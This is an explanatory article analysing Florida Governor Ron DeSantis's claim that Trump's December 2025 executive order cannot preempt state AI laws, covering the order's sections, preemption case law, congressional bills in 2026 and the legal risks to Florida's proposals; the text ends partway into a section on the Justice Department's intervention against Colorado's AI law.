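# Ron DeSantis's response to Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws

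## The executive order and what DeSantis said about it

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order meant to curb state regulation of artificial intelligence. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis, a fellow Republican, said that an executive order cannot override state law and that Florida would still write its own AI rules.

DeSantis was about to begin his last year in office, because Florida's constitution barred him from seeking a third consecutive term in 2026. Any AI law he wanted to sign had to pass the state legislature before he left in January 2027.

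An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to federal officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders and no statute gives presidents a general power to issue them, though presidents have done so since George Washington. Richards explained in *Executive Orders* (2021) that an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II or on power that Congress has delegated. Presidents have used executive orders to bar racial discrimination in the armed forces and to set up advisory committees. A later president can generally revoke an earlier president's orders. Orders mostly affect people outside the government indirectly. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Presidential Directives* (2019) that an order can affect private citizens by changing how officials implement the law.

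Preemption occurs when valid federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two forms. Express preemption occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law. Implied preemption occurs when a state law conflicts with federal law or enters a field that federal law already occupies. For example, if Congress passed a chatbot statute that barred state rules on the subject, Florida could no longer enforce a chatbot law of its own.

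### From the Senate vote to the signing

Trump turned to an executive order after two attempts in Congress failed. On 22 May 2025 the House passed his budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. Large technology companies and Trump's technology advisers wanted this moratorium, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas led the push for it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. She and Cruz then agreed on a five-year version that would have exempted certain state laws.

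That deal collapsed during a night of amendment votes, according to Inside Privacy, and Blackburn joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in a motion to strike the whole clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it early on 1 July. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) described the result as a loss for Silicon Valley leaders and White House officials. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the one vote to keep the clause. Cruz must therefore have voted to remove his own provision, so more senators probably wanted some kind of pause than the tally suggests. Trump signed the bill on 4 July without the moratorium.

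House Republicans tried again in November, when Steve Scalise, the majority leader, looked for a way to add a similar ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill to which members of Congress often attach unrelated measures. Trump backed him, writing on social media, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill", as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). In the same weeks, a draft executive order against state AI laws leaked to the press, but the White House held it back amid opposition in Congress, including from some Republicans. DeSantis wrote on X in November that the moratorium would be "a subsidy to Big Tech", as quoted in StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*.

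The attempt to use the defence bill to ban state AI laws failed in the first week of December. Scalise conceded on 2 December that the bill "wasn't the best place for this to fit", and the text released on 7 December did not include the ban. Between those dates, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) cited three sources who said that the executive order was under consideration again.

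On 4 December, a week before the order, DeSantis proposed what the Florida Governor's Office called an Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights (*Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights*, 2025). He announced it in The Villages, a retirement community in central Florida. The package contained consumer, privacy and child-protection rules, with a companion proposal on data centres. DeSantis linked the plan to the moratorium, writing on X that day that a ten-year ban would keep Florida from "enacting important protections for individuals, children and families" (Washington Examiner, *DeSantis rolls out AI regulation proposal*).

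Early on Monday 8 December Trump announced on his Truth Social network that he would sign a "ONE RULE Executive Order" that week. There had to be "only One Rulebook" for AI, he wrote, because no company could be expected to seek 50 approvals for everything it did. DeSantis replied on X within hours, without waiting for a text:

> "An executive order doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action."

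DeSantis said Congress could "theoretically" preempt state AI laws through legislation. But he said it had proposed no "coherent regulatory scheme" and had only wanted to block the states for ten years, which he called "an AI amnesty". He doubted Congress had the votes because the idea was so unpopular with the public. WUSF's *President Donald Trump eyes AI regulation amid Florida attention* printed most of the post.

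DeSantis wrote his best-known line on the subject three days before Trump signed the order. He had seen Trump's promise of a single rule, and perhaps the leaked draft. Roll Call's *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws* (2025) pointed out that the announcement did not make clear whether the order would try to preempt state laws or would set a national standard, and the November draft would have done neither by itself. E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* later quoted the post among governors' reactions to the signed order, but it was a response to the announcement, as Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025) correctly reported. The post is best read as a general statement about what executive orders can do. DeSantis gave his view of this order a week later.

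Trump signed the order in the Oval Office on Thursday 11 December, with Cruz beside him. He said AI companies "can't go to 50 different sources" for approval, Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Like DeSantis, Republican governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas opposed the effort. Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah, wrote that day that he would have preferred an order that left state laws alone.

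### What the order contains

The Federal Register published the official text of Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has nine sections.

In Section 1, Trump made three complaints about state laws. The first was that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The second was that some states require companies to build "ideological bias" into their models. His example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he wrote "may even force AI models to produce false results". The third was that some state laws reach beyond the state's borders and so impinge on interstate commerce. He proposed a national standard as the remedy and wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create it. He presented the rest of the order as a way to check the "most onerous and excessive"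 state laws until that standard exists.

In one sentence, section 2 of the order sets a policy of sustaining and enhancing US global dominance in AI "through a minimally burdensome national policy framework". Later sections use this policy as the standard for judging state laws. The order does not define "onerous" or "minimally burdensome", so federal officials have considerable discretion to decide which state laws conflict with the policy.

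Section 3 requires the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. The task force may sue on the grounds that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful in the Attorney General's judgment. It is to consult White House advisers, including the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto (then the venture capitalist David Sacks), about which laws warrant a challenge.

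Section 4 directs the Secretary of Commerce to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The evaluation must identify onerous laws and any that the department thinks the task force should take up. At a minimum, it must cover laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The secretary may also list state laws that promote innovation.

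Section 5 of the order requires the Commerce Department to declare states with onerous AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The money is the "non-deployment funds" of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, a $42.5 billion federal fund for rural internet. These funds are available for purposes other than building networks. For discretionary grants, agencies only have to assess whether they may attach conditions. Under those conditions, a state without a conflicting AI law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant money lasted.

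Under section 6, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission must open a proceeding on whether to set national rules for what companies report and disclose about their AI models. Such rules would override any state laws that conflict with them. Section 7 requires the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement on how the existing federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI. The statement must explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. The implied argument is that a company that alters a true answer to satisfy a state would be deceiving its customers, which federal law already forbids.

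Section 8 turns to Congress. Sacks and the president's science adviser are to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on:

- child safety
- computing and data centre infrastructure, apart from generally applicable permitting reforms
- a state government's own purchase and use of AI
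- "other topics as shall be determined"

The leaked draft had no such list of exceptions, as Morrison Foerster (2025) observed. The exceptions limit only the recommendation to Congress. Sections 3 to 5 contain no carve-out for child safety, so the text does not stop the task force from suing over a state child safety law. Sacks said that the administration did not intend to do so: "We're not pushing back on that."

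Under the general provisions in Section 9, officials must implement the order "consistent with applicable law" and within the money Congress has appropriated. An agency still needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to withhold a grant or displace a state law.

Each operative section of the order directs a federal official to do something, and that action would affect a state only after a further step.

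| Section | Who must act | Deadline | How the result could reach a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | 10 January 2026 | A lawsuit, which a court would decide |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | A place on the list, which can lead to a suit or a loss of funds |
| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce | 11 March 2026 | Ineligibility for part of the BEAD money |
| 5(b) | All agencies with discretionary grants | None | New conditions on grants |
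| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | 90 days after the Commerce list | A federal disclosure standard, if the commission adopts one |
| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | 11 March 2026 | A federal position on when existing law preempts state law |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | None | A federal statute, if Congress passes one |

Lawyers who advise companies on compliance read the text the same way. Baker Botts wrote that the order "does not itself preempt, repeal, or invalidate any state AI law", and Crowell & Moring (2025) told clients that it was not self-executing. Signing the order therefore did not change companies' obligations under state AI laws.

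### The roundtable in Jupiter

DeSantis responded more fully on Monday 15 December, at a roundtable on AI at Florida Atlantic University's honours college in Jupiter. He sat with parents who blame chatbots for harm to their children. One was Megan Garcia of Orlando, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after forming a relationship with a chatbot on the platform Character.AI.

After the order was issued, DeSantis told his audience to read it and rejected claims that it blocked the states. "First of all, an executive order can't block states", Fox Business' *DeSantis says Florida can regulate AI despite Trump's executive order* quoted him as saying. He said preemption was possible on certain issues, but only through legislation under Article I of the Constitution, which sets out the powers of Congress. In a remark closer to the order's wording, reported by Orlando Weekly, he said he was not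 concerned about it "because it doesn't apply against the states directly".

DeSantis also made a second, independent argument. He said the order encouraged states to do much of what Florida planned, especially on child safety, so his proposals were "going to be very consistent" with it even on a broad reading. "But irrespective, clearly we have a right to do this", he added, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward*. His 8 December post did not make this argument, and could not have, because the exceptions in section 8 were not yet public. He did not expect the Justice Department to sue over Florida's rules, and he thought the state would win if it did. The plan would go ahead, as Costeines reported in *DeSantis Moves Forward with AI Protection Plans Despite Executive Order* (2025).

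DeSantis made three testable claims in the post and the Jupiter remarks. He said that only Congress can override state law, and that a president cannot do it by executive order. He said that Florida had little to fear from federal lawsuits. He also promised that Florida would pass its own AI rules, which he could not do alone. On the day of his post, a spokeswoman for the Florida House, which his own party controlled, said that any larger regulatory framework "should be had at the federal level not in the states".

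## Whether a president or only Congress can override state AI laws

DeSantis's claim about executive orders relies on the principle that only valid federal law overrides state law. Congress makes that law, using the powers listed in Article I of the Constitution. An executive order is not an act of Congress, so by this reasoning Trump's order could not stop Florida from passing or enforcing AI rules.

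The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties. It mentions neither executive orders nor federal agency regulations, but the Supreme Court has long allowed those regulations to displace state law. A court would therefore ask whether an executive order rests on the Constitution or an act of Congress, as the Supreme Court did in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), which ended President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills.

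### The memorandum that did not bind Texas

The closest precedent for DeSantis's argument is a death penalty case. A Texas jury convicted José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for his part in the murder of two teenage girls. Texas officials never told him that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, a right under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had violated the treaty in his case and dozens of others, and had to review the convictions and sentences. But Texas law restricted prisoners from challenging a conviction a second time. President George W. Bush then wrote a memorandum to his attorney general declaring that state courts would give effect to the international ruling.

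In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the treaties bound the United States internationally, but held that they did not have the force of law in American courts without a statute, which Congress had not passed. The president could not give them that force on his own, so his memorandum did not override the Texas rule. Texas executed Medellín that August. Ted Cruz argued the case as Texas's solicitor general, and later stood beside Trump at the signing of the AI order.

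Bush had a stronger legal basis than Trump because he was trying to carry out a treaty the Senate had approved. Trump had no treaty or statute on state AI laws to carry out. But Bush tried to tell state courts what to do, while Trump's order instructs only federal officials. If Florida had sued, arguing that the order unlawfully preempted its laws, the Justice Department could have answered that the order did not preempt any state law.

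### Where "can't" goes too far

DeSantis wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't" preempt state legislation. He turned out to be right about this order, but "can't" is too broad because the Supreme Court has allowed executive action to displace state law in several situations.

An executive order can override state law when it rests on authority from Congress. In *Old Dominion Branch v. Austin* (1974), a letter carriers' union in Richmond, Virginia, had listed non-members in its newsletter as "scabs" and printed a definition that called a scab a traitor. Three of them sued for libel and won damages under Virginia law, but the Supreme Court threw out the awards. President Nixon had issued an executive order protecting union activity among federal employees. Because a statute let the president regulate those employees' conduct, the order could create rights that overrode Virginia's libel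 law. However, Nixon's order dealt with the federal government's own workforce, while state AI laws mostly regulate private companies.

Agency regulations are a more common example. In *Fidelity Federal Savings & Loan v. de la Cuesta* (1982), the Supreme Court held that federal regulations can preempt state law as fully as statutes can, and that a federal regulation on home loans overrode California law. The agency must act within the power Congress gave it. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Court refused to let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) override state rules on how telephone companies accounted for depreciation, because Congress had left that subject to the states.

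The president can also sometimes displace state law through an agreement with a foreign government, without a Senate vote. California once required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families recover unpaid claims. President Clinton had agreed with Germany to handle such claims through a German foundation. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down California's law 5–4 because it interfered with the policy behind that agreement. In *Medellín*, Roberts treated such cases as a narrow exception based on presidents' long practice of settling claims with other countries.

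Trump's AI order fits none of these situations. According to the Federal Register text, he issued it under "the authority vested in me as President by the Constitution and the laws", a standard opening. The statutes he cited concern the Commerce Department's telecommunications work, the BEAD broadband programme and the federal ban on deceptive business practices. None of them lets a president set aside state AI laws, and the order invokes no foreign agreement.

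### Whether the two commissions could do it

The order could still have led to preemption through sections 6 and 7, which concern the FCC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress created both agencies, and they can issue binding rules.

Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, argued that his agency had a role in preempting burdensome state AI rules. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the FCC, replied at a January hearing that "Congress has not given the agency that power", according to Route Fifty's *House hearings highlight AI divides* (2026). Pallone's argument was stronger. The main statute behind the FCC's power covers communication by wire and radio, while an AI model is software that people reach over a network. A federal appeals court also ruled in *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net neutrality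 laws after giving up its authority to regulate broadband in that way. Carr would have to show that Congress had given the FCC authority over AI models before the agency could override state disclosure rules for them.

The FTC has a stronger legal basis, since its ban on unfair and deceptive practices already applies to AI companies. But section 7 asks its chairman only for a policy statement, which explains how an agency reads the law and does not bind states. If a state required a company to deceive its customers, the company could argue in court that the federal statute preempted the state law, with or without the chairman's statement. It would be hard to show, however, that a law against discrimination, for instance, compels deception. The FTC also has a poor record of overriding states. In *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990), an appeals court struck down a rule that declared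 certain state restrictions on optometrists to be unfair practices, because the statute did not give the agency authority over states acting as governments.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) pointed out that the Supreme Court has also ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges would now decide for themselves whether either commission could preempt state AI laws.

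### What lawyers and the order's defenders concluded

Most of the lawyers who commented in December 2025 agreed with DeSantis that a president cannot override state AI laws by executive order. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, concluded that neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president that power. It added that the order created no new right to sue, so the Justice Department would have to base any lawsuit on a federal statute or the Constitution. Lyrissa Lidsky, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Florida, told E&E News that Trump was "usurping the legislative role". The law firm Goodwin (2025) described the order as a set of "indirect methods", which Trump needed because Congress had not given him direct authority.

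OpenAI had taken a similar view months earlier, although it stood to gain from a single national rule. In a March 2025 memorandum to the White House, the company wrote that preempting state AI laws "will require an act of Congress", according to the Washington Examiner (2025).

Some descriptions made the order sound stronger than it was. The line introducing *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) described the White House as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state rules, but the summary below it listed only instructions to federal officials. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also described the order imprecisely. E&E News reported that he said in the Oval Office, "What we need is a single federal standard, and that's what the EO says." Trump called for such a standard in the order but did not set one.

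Two days before the signing, Sacks argued on X that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in a second, run it in a third and deliver it over national networks. He called this "clearly interstate commerce" in the post, which Goodwin quoted, and said the framers meant the federal government to regulate it. Congress probably could regulate AI on this basis, but the Constitution gives the power over interstate commerce to Congress, so his argument supports a statute and offers little support for an executive order. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, told Michigan Public that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time".

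Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law offered a better defence. In an opinion article that the Washington Examiner summarised, he argued that a state's laws apply only within its borders and that the Justice Department has a duty to step in when a state tries to govern the whole country. He considers an order telling the department to do so constitutional, as long as it targets such laws. This is compatible with what DeSantis said, because a judge applying the Constitution would strike down the state law.

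The order could still have discouraged states from legislating. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that works on child safety and AI risks, told Michigan Public that the "chilling effect" on states would be huge even if courts overturned everything in the order. Legislators who accepted DeSantis's argument that Florida had the right to act could still worry about the consequences for the state.

### The "amnesty" objection

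DeSantis used "AI amnesty" to mean a federal ban on state AI rules without federal rules to replace them, which would leave AI companies unregulated on many subjects. The term is a slight exaggeration, because general laws on fraud, injury and discrimination would probably still have applied to AI companies under most versions of the moratorium.

DeSantis may have conceded too much when he accepted that Congress could preempt the states. Goodwin questioned whether Congress can preempt state laws without passing federal AI rules. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from authorising sports betting, reasoning that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. The opinion approved of a 1978 law that stopped states from regulating airline fares while the federal government was deregulating them,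 because that law gave airlines a right to be free of state rules. A ban on state AI laws might therefore survive if Congress wrote it as a right for AI companies.

Supporters of a single national rule first argued that complying with many state laws is a burden, as Trump did when he complained about 50 separate approvals. E&E News reported that 38 states had adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025 by July. That summer, Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argued against DeSantis's position in a Blaze Media column, *AI faces death by a thousand state regulations* (2025). He wrote that even laws that agree with each other create compliance work. His example was a Pennsylvania bill on sexual images made with AI, a subject that Congress had just covered in the Take It Down Act. This work would be hardest for small companies because they have fewer lawyers.

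Trump overstated the burden of keeping track of many laws, though it is real. The state laws that Michigan Public listed ban fake nude images, require companies to disclose their use of AI, or protect whistleblowers. A company has to follow such laws, but it does not need a state's approval before it releases a product. DeSantis's complaint about the lack of a federal scheme was a fair answer to the moratorium, but it is a weaker answer to a bill that contains federal rules.

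Trump's other main argument was competition with China. "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi", he said at the signing. DeSantis replied in Jupiter that the products he wanted to regulate had nothing to do with that competition. "China is not even competing in that", he said of AI that harms children, according to Central Florida Public Media. His argument works well for companion chatbots, but it doesn't address state laws on how companies build their most advanced models, where delay could matter to the competition.

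DeSantis was least convincing on California. Frazier argued that companies cannot realistically train a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California can shape the product people use in Florida. According to Orlando Weekly, DeSantis said he did not want California doing "woke" things either, "but that's not a reason to take away Florida's rights". He added that technology companies leaned that way even without California's influence. But if California's rules shape a model used across the country, they will still affect Floridians even if Florida is free to pass its own laws. A federal law aimed only at rules on model training would have met this concern and left Florida free to regulate chatbots.

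DeSantis doubted that Congress had the votes because of public opinion, and polling gives him some support. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask whether states or Congress should write the rules. The result suggests that most people would oppose a ban on state AI laws with nothing in their place, but it does not show that they would oppose a strong national law that replaced state ones.

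### Congress in 2026

In March 2026 the White House published the legislative framework the order had called for, asking Congress to set a national approach and preempt state laws that were too burdensome. An ordinary bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats, so the plan needed Democratic votes. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said in late March that talks with the White House were still "at that conceptual level," according to Politico's *Trump's partisan AI pitch stalls on the Hill* (2026).

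On 4 June two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first serious bipartisan text, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other members joined them, including Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

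This clause was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium because states could still have regulated how companies offer and use AI systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), it would have most affected the laws on advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. A law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would have been easier to preserve, but a law that required changes to a model's training or design before release might not have survived. Most of DeSantis's proposals, such as parental controls and notices that a user is talking to a machine, seem to be the first kind of law.

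The draft partly met DeSantis's objection by pairing preemption with federal rules. Others still opposed it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". States could not have responded if developers created a new danger that the federal rules did not cover.

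Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reported on 10 June that the White House was meanwhile separately offering to support several online safety measures in exchange for blocking state AI laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act on digital replicas of people, and federal age verification. DeSantis responded on X the next day to a Politico report on the talks. He wrote that preempting the states without "a sensible federal framework" was "just an amnesty for Big Tech".

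He called the idea "bad policy and even worse politics" when combined with what he described as a potential bailout of OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026). His position had not changed since December. He still left room for preemption that came with a "sensible" federal framework, a term that left him free to decide which frameworks qualified. The reported bargain included new federal duties for technology companies, unlike the 2025 moratorium, which was only a ban. But online safety rules would not have replaced everything in state AI laws, such as Florida's proposed limits on insurers that use AI to deny claims.

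Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would set one national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting on catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of comments, and they won Public Knowledge's endorsement, according to a statement republished by Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still objected to the preemption of state safeguards. The House sent the bill to committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September.

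By then Congress had little time left before the November elections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus remained "elusive" and that Trump still opposed regulation. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a fairly weak one on electricity costs. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) had found in June that states were regulating AI more than before the order.

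Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now but thought it could bring a federal standard. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass will expire then, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic Congress would probably want stronger federal rules in return for limiting the states, and Trump could veto such a bill. DeSantis had doubted that Congress had the votes for a general law preempting state AI rules, and a year later, as of early December 2026, it had not passed one.

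## Whether federal lawsuits or funding cuts could stop Florida

DeSantis argued in Jupiter that his proposals were "very consistent" with the order. He said a federal lawsuit against Florida was unlikely and that the state would win if there were one. "They're worried about California, Colorado, doing really crazy things", he said, according to MEAWW's *Ron DeSantis insists Florida can advance AI policies alongside federal oversight* (2025).

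### What Florida proposed and what the order exempts

The Florida Governor's Office published a plan on 4 December 2025 with nine AI provisions and a separate list for data centres. Section 8(b) of the order sets out the kinds of state law that the White House may not ask Congress to preempt. Only some of Florida's proposals fit those exceptions.

| Florida proposal | What it would do | Exception in section 8(b) |
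|---|---|---|
| Parental controls | Let parents read a child's chatbot conversations, set hours of use and receive alerts about concerning behaviour | Child safety |
| Sexual deepfakes | Re-enact Florida's existing protections, including those for minors | Child safety, for images of minors |
| Chatbot notices | Make companies tell consumers when they are dealing with AI | None |
| Name and likeness | Ban AI from using a person's name or image without consent, where this causes harm or sells a product | None |
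| AI therapy | Stop companies from offering "licensed" therapy or counselling through AI | None |
| Insurance claims | Stop insurers from using AI as the sole basis for denying or adjusting a claim, and let the state regulator inspect their models | None |
| Data privacy (two provisions) | Require companies to keep data entered into AI secure, and bar them from selling or sharing identifying information | None |
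| Chinese AI tools | Ban state and local agencies from using DeepSeek and other AI made in China | Government procurement and use |
| Data centres | Protect residents' utility bills and water, end subsidies, and let local governments refuse construction | Data centre infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms |

DeSantis was right that the child-safety rules he emphasised in Jupiter are consistent with the order, but "very consistent" overstates how well the whole package fits. Chatbot notices and model inspections for insurers are closer to the order's targets, because under section 4 the Commerce Department must look for disclosure rules that may violate the First Amendment. The local power to refuse data centres could also conflict with a federal permitting reform.

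The order's exceptions apply only to the White House's proposal to Congress, so they did not protect even Florida's parental controls from a lawsuit or a funding cut. Florida could not have asked a judge to enforce the exceptions anyway, because under section 9 of the Federal Register text, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

Florida could rely only on officials' stated intentions. Besides Sacks's remark about child safety, the White House had said by June 2026 that it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children (Fortune, 2026). That assurance would cover much more of Florida's package than section 8(b) does, but the administration could withdraw it.

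DeSantis also told his audience that much of what Florida planned was what federal officials were "encouraging states to do", according to Fox Business. The order does not encourage states to pass child-safety or consumer laws. The closest it comes is Section 4, which lets the Commerce Department list state laws that promote AI innovation. Section 1 calls for the protection of children, but as part of a national framework. It would have been more accurate to say that the White House planned to leave some of these subjects to the states.

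### The Commerce Clause and the Tenth Amendment

DeSantis said that Florida would prevail when asked about the dormant Commerce Clause, the first ground for a lawsuit that the order lists. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long held that this also limits the states, even where Congress has not acted. A state may not favour its own businesses over those elsewhere. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), even a law that treats both alike can fail if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

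*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so most of the affected farmers were elsewhere. The producers conceded that the law did not discriminate against them but argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country. All nine justices refused to adopt a general rule against state laws with such effects. The Court also rejected the producers' claim that the law's burden on them was excessive, but only by five votes to four, and the majority disagreed about why.

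Like the pork law, a Florida chatbot law would apply to products offered in the state, wherever the company was based. The Justice Department could reply that a company cannot realistically run a different chatbot in each state. But MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told a federal court in 2026 that it would suspend features for users in Minnesota because of a law there. A company that can switch off a feature in one state can probably add a notice or a parental control in one. A rule that forced a company to retrain its model would be more vulnerable, since four justices in *Ross* would have let the pork producers try to prove that their burden was too great.

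The insurance proposal has extra protection. Congress left insurance regulation largely to the states in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, and the Supreme Court has held that the act shields state insurance rules from dormant Commerce Clause challenges.

The Tenth Amendment is the closest constitutional basis for DeSantis's claim that "we have a right to do this." It reserves to the states or the people the powers that the Constitution neither gives to the federal government nor denies to the states. Florida therefore needs no federal permission to pass a consumer protection law. The Supreme Court also relies on the amendment to stop the federal government from giving orders to state officials. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), for example, it struck down a federal requirement that local police check the backgrounds of handgun buyers.

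The Tenth Amendment would give Florida little help against the lawsuits that the order describes. It does not reserve to the states any power that the Constitution denies them, including the power to pass a law that violates the First Amendment. It also does not protect a state law that conflicts with a valid federal statute. DeSantis's prediction that Florida would win depended much more on the details of each law than on states' rights in general.

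### How a Florida chatbot law would fare under the First Amendment

Florida faces a bigger legal risk from free speech claims than from interstate commerce claims. A company can also bring a free speech claim without waiting for the Justice Department.

Judges have not settled whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Megan Garcia, who sat with DeSantis in Jupiter, had sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida over her son's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. Her ruling helps Florida, but it was preliminary and does not bind other judges.

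The notice requirement would probably survive. Courts usually let governments require businesses to make short factual disclosures, and a statement that the user is talking to a machine is clearly factual.

How courts would rule on parental controls is harder to predict. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and rejected the state's argument that it was helping parents. In November 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Florida let the state enforce, while a challenge continued, a 2024 law that keeps children under 14 off some social media platforms. Florida's chatbot proposal was milder in one respect, since it would give parents tools instead of banning young users outright. But a teenager could object to a parent reading private conversations, especially about health or religion.

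The limit on AI therapy became more vulnerable to a legal challenge in 2026, when the Supreme Court ruled on Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, which aims to change a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity, for minors. The Court held in *Chiles v. Salazar* that the ban was viewpoint-based and probably violated a talk therapist's right to free speech. Bloomberg Law's *Missouri Conversion Therapy Ban Case Poised to Be Sent Back* (2026) reported that both sides in a similar dispute accepted that the ruling controlled their case. Florida's rule differs from Colorado's ban in an important way because it would apply whatever opinions a chatbot expressed. A company could still use *Chiles* to argue that talk therapy is speech, and a court would then have to decide whether that protection extends to software.

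### The intervention against Colorado

The Justice Department first joined a case against a state AI law on 24 April 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. The case challenged a Colorado law that Trump had criticised in the order, the only state AI law he named there. The law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. xAI had sued on 9 April, before the law took effect.

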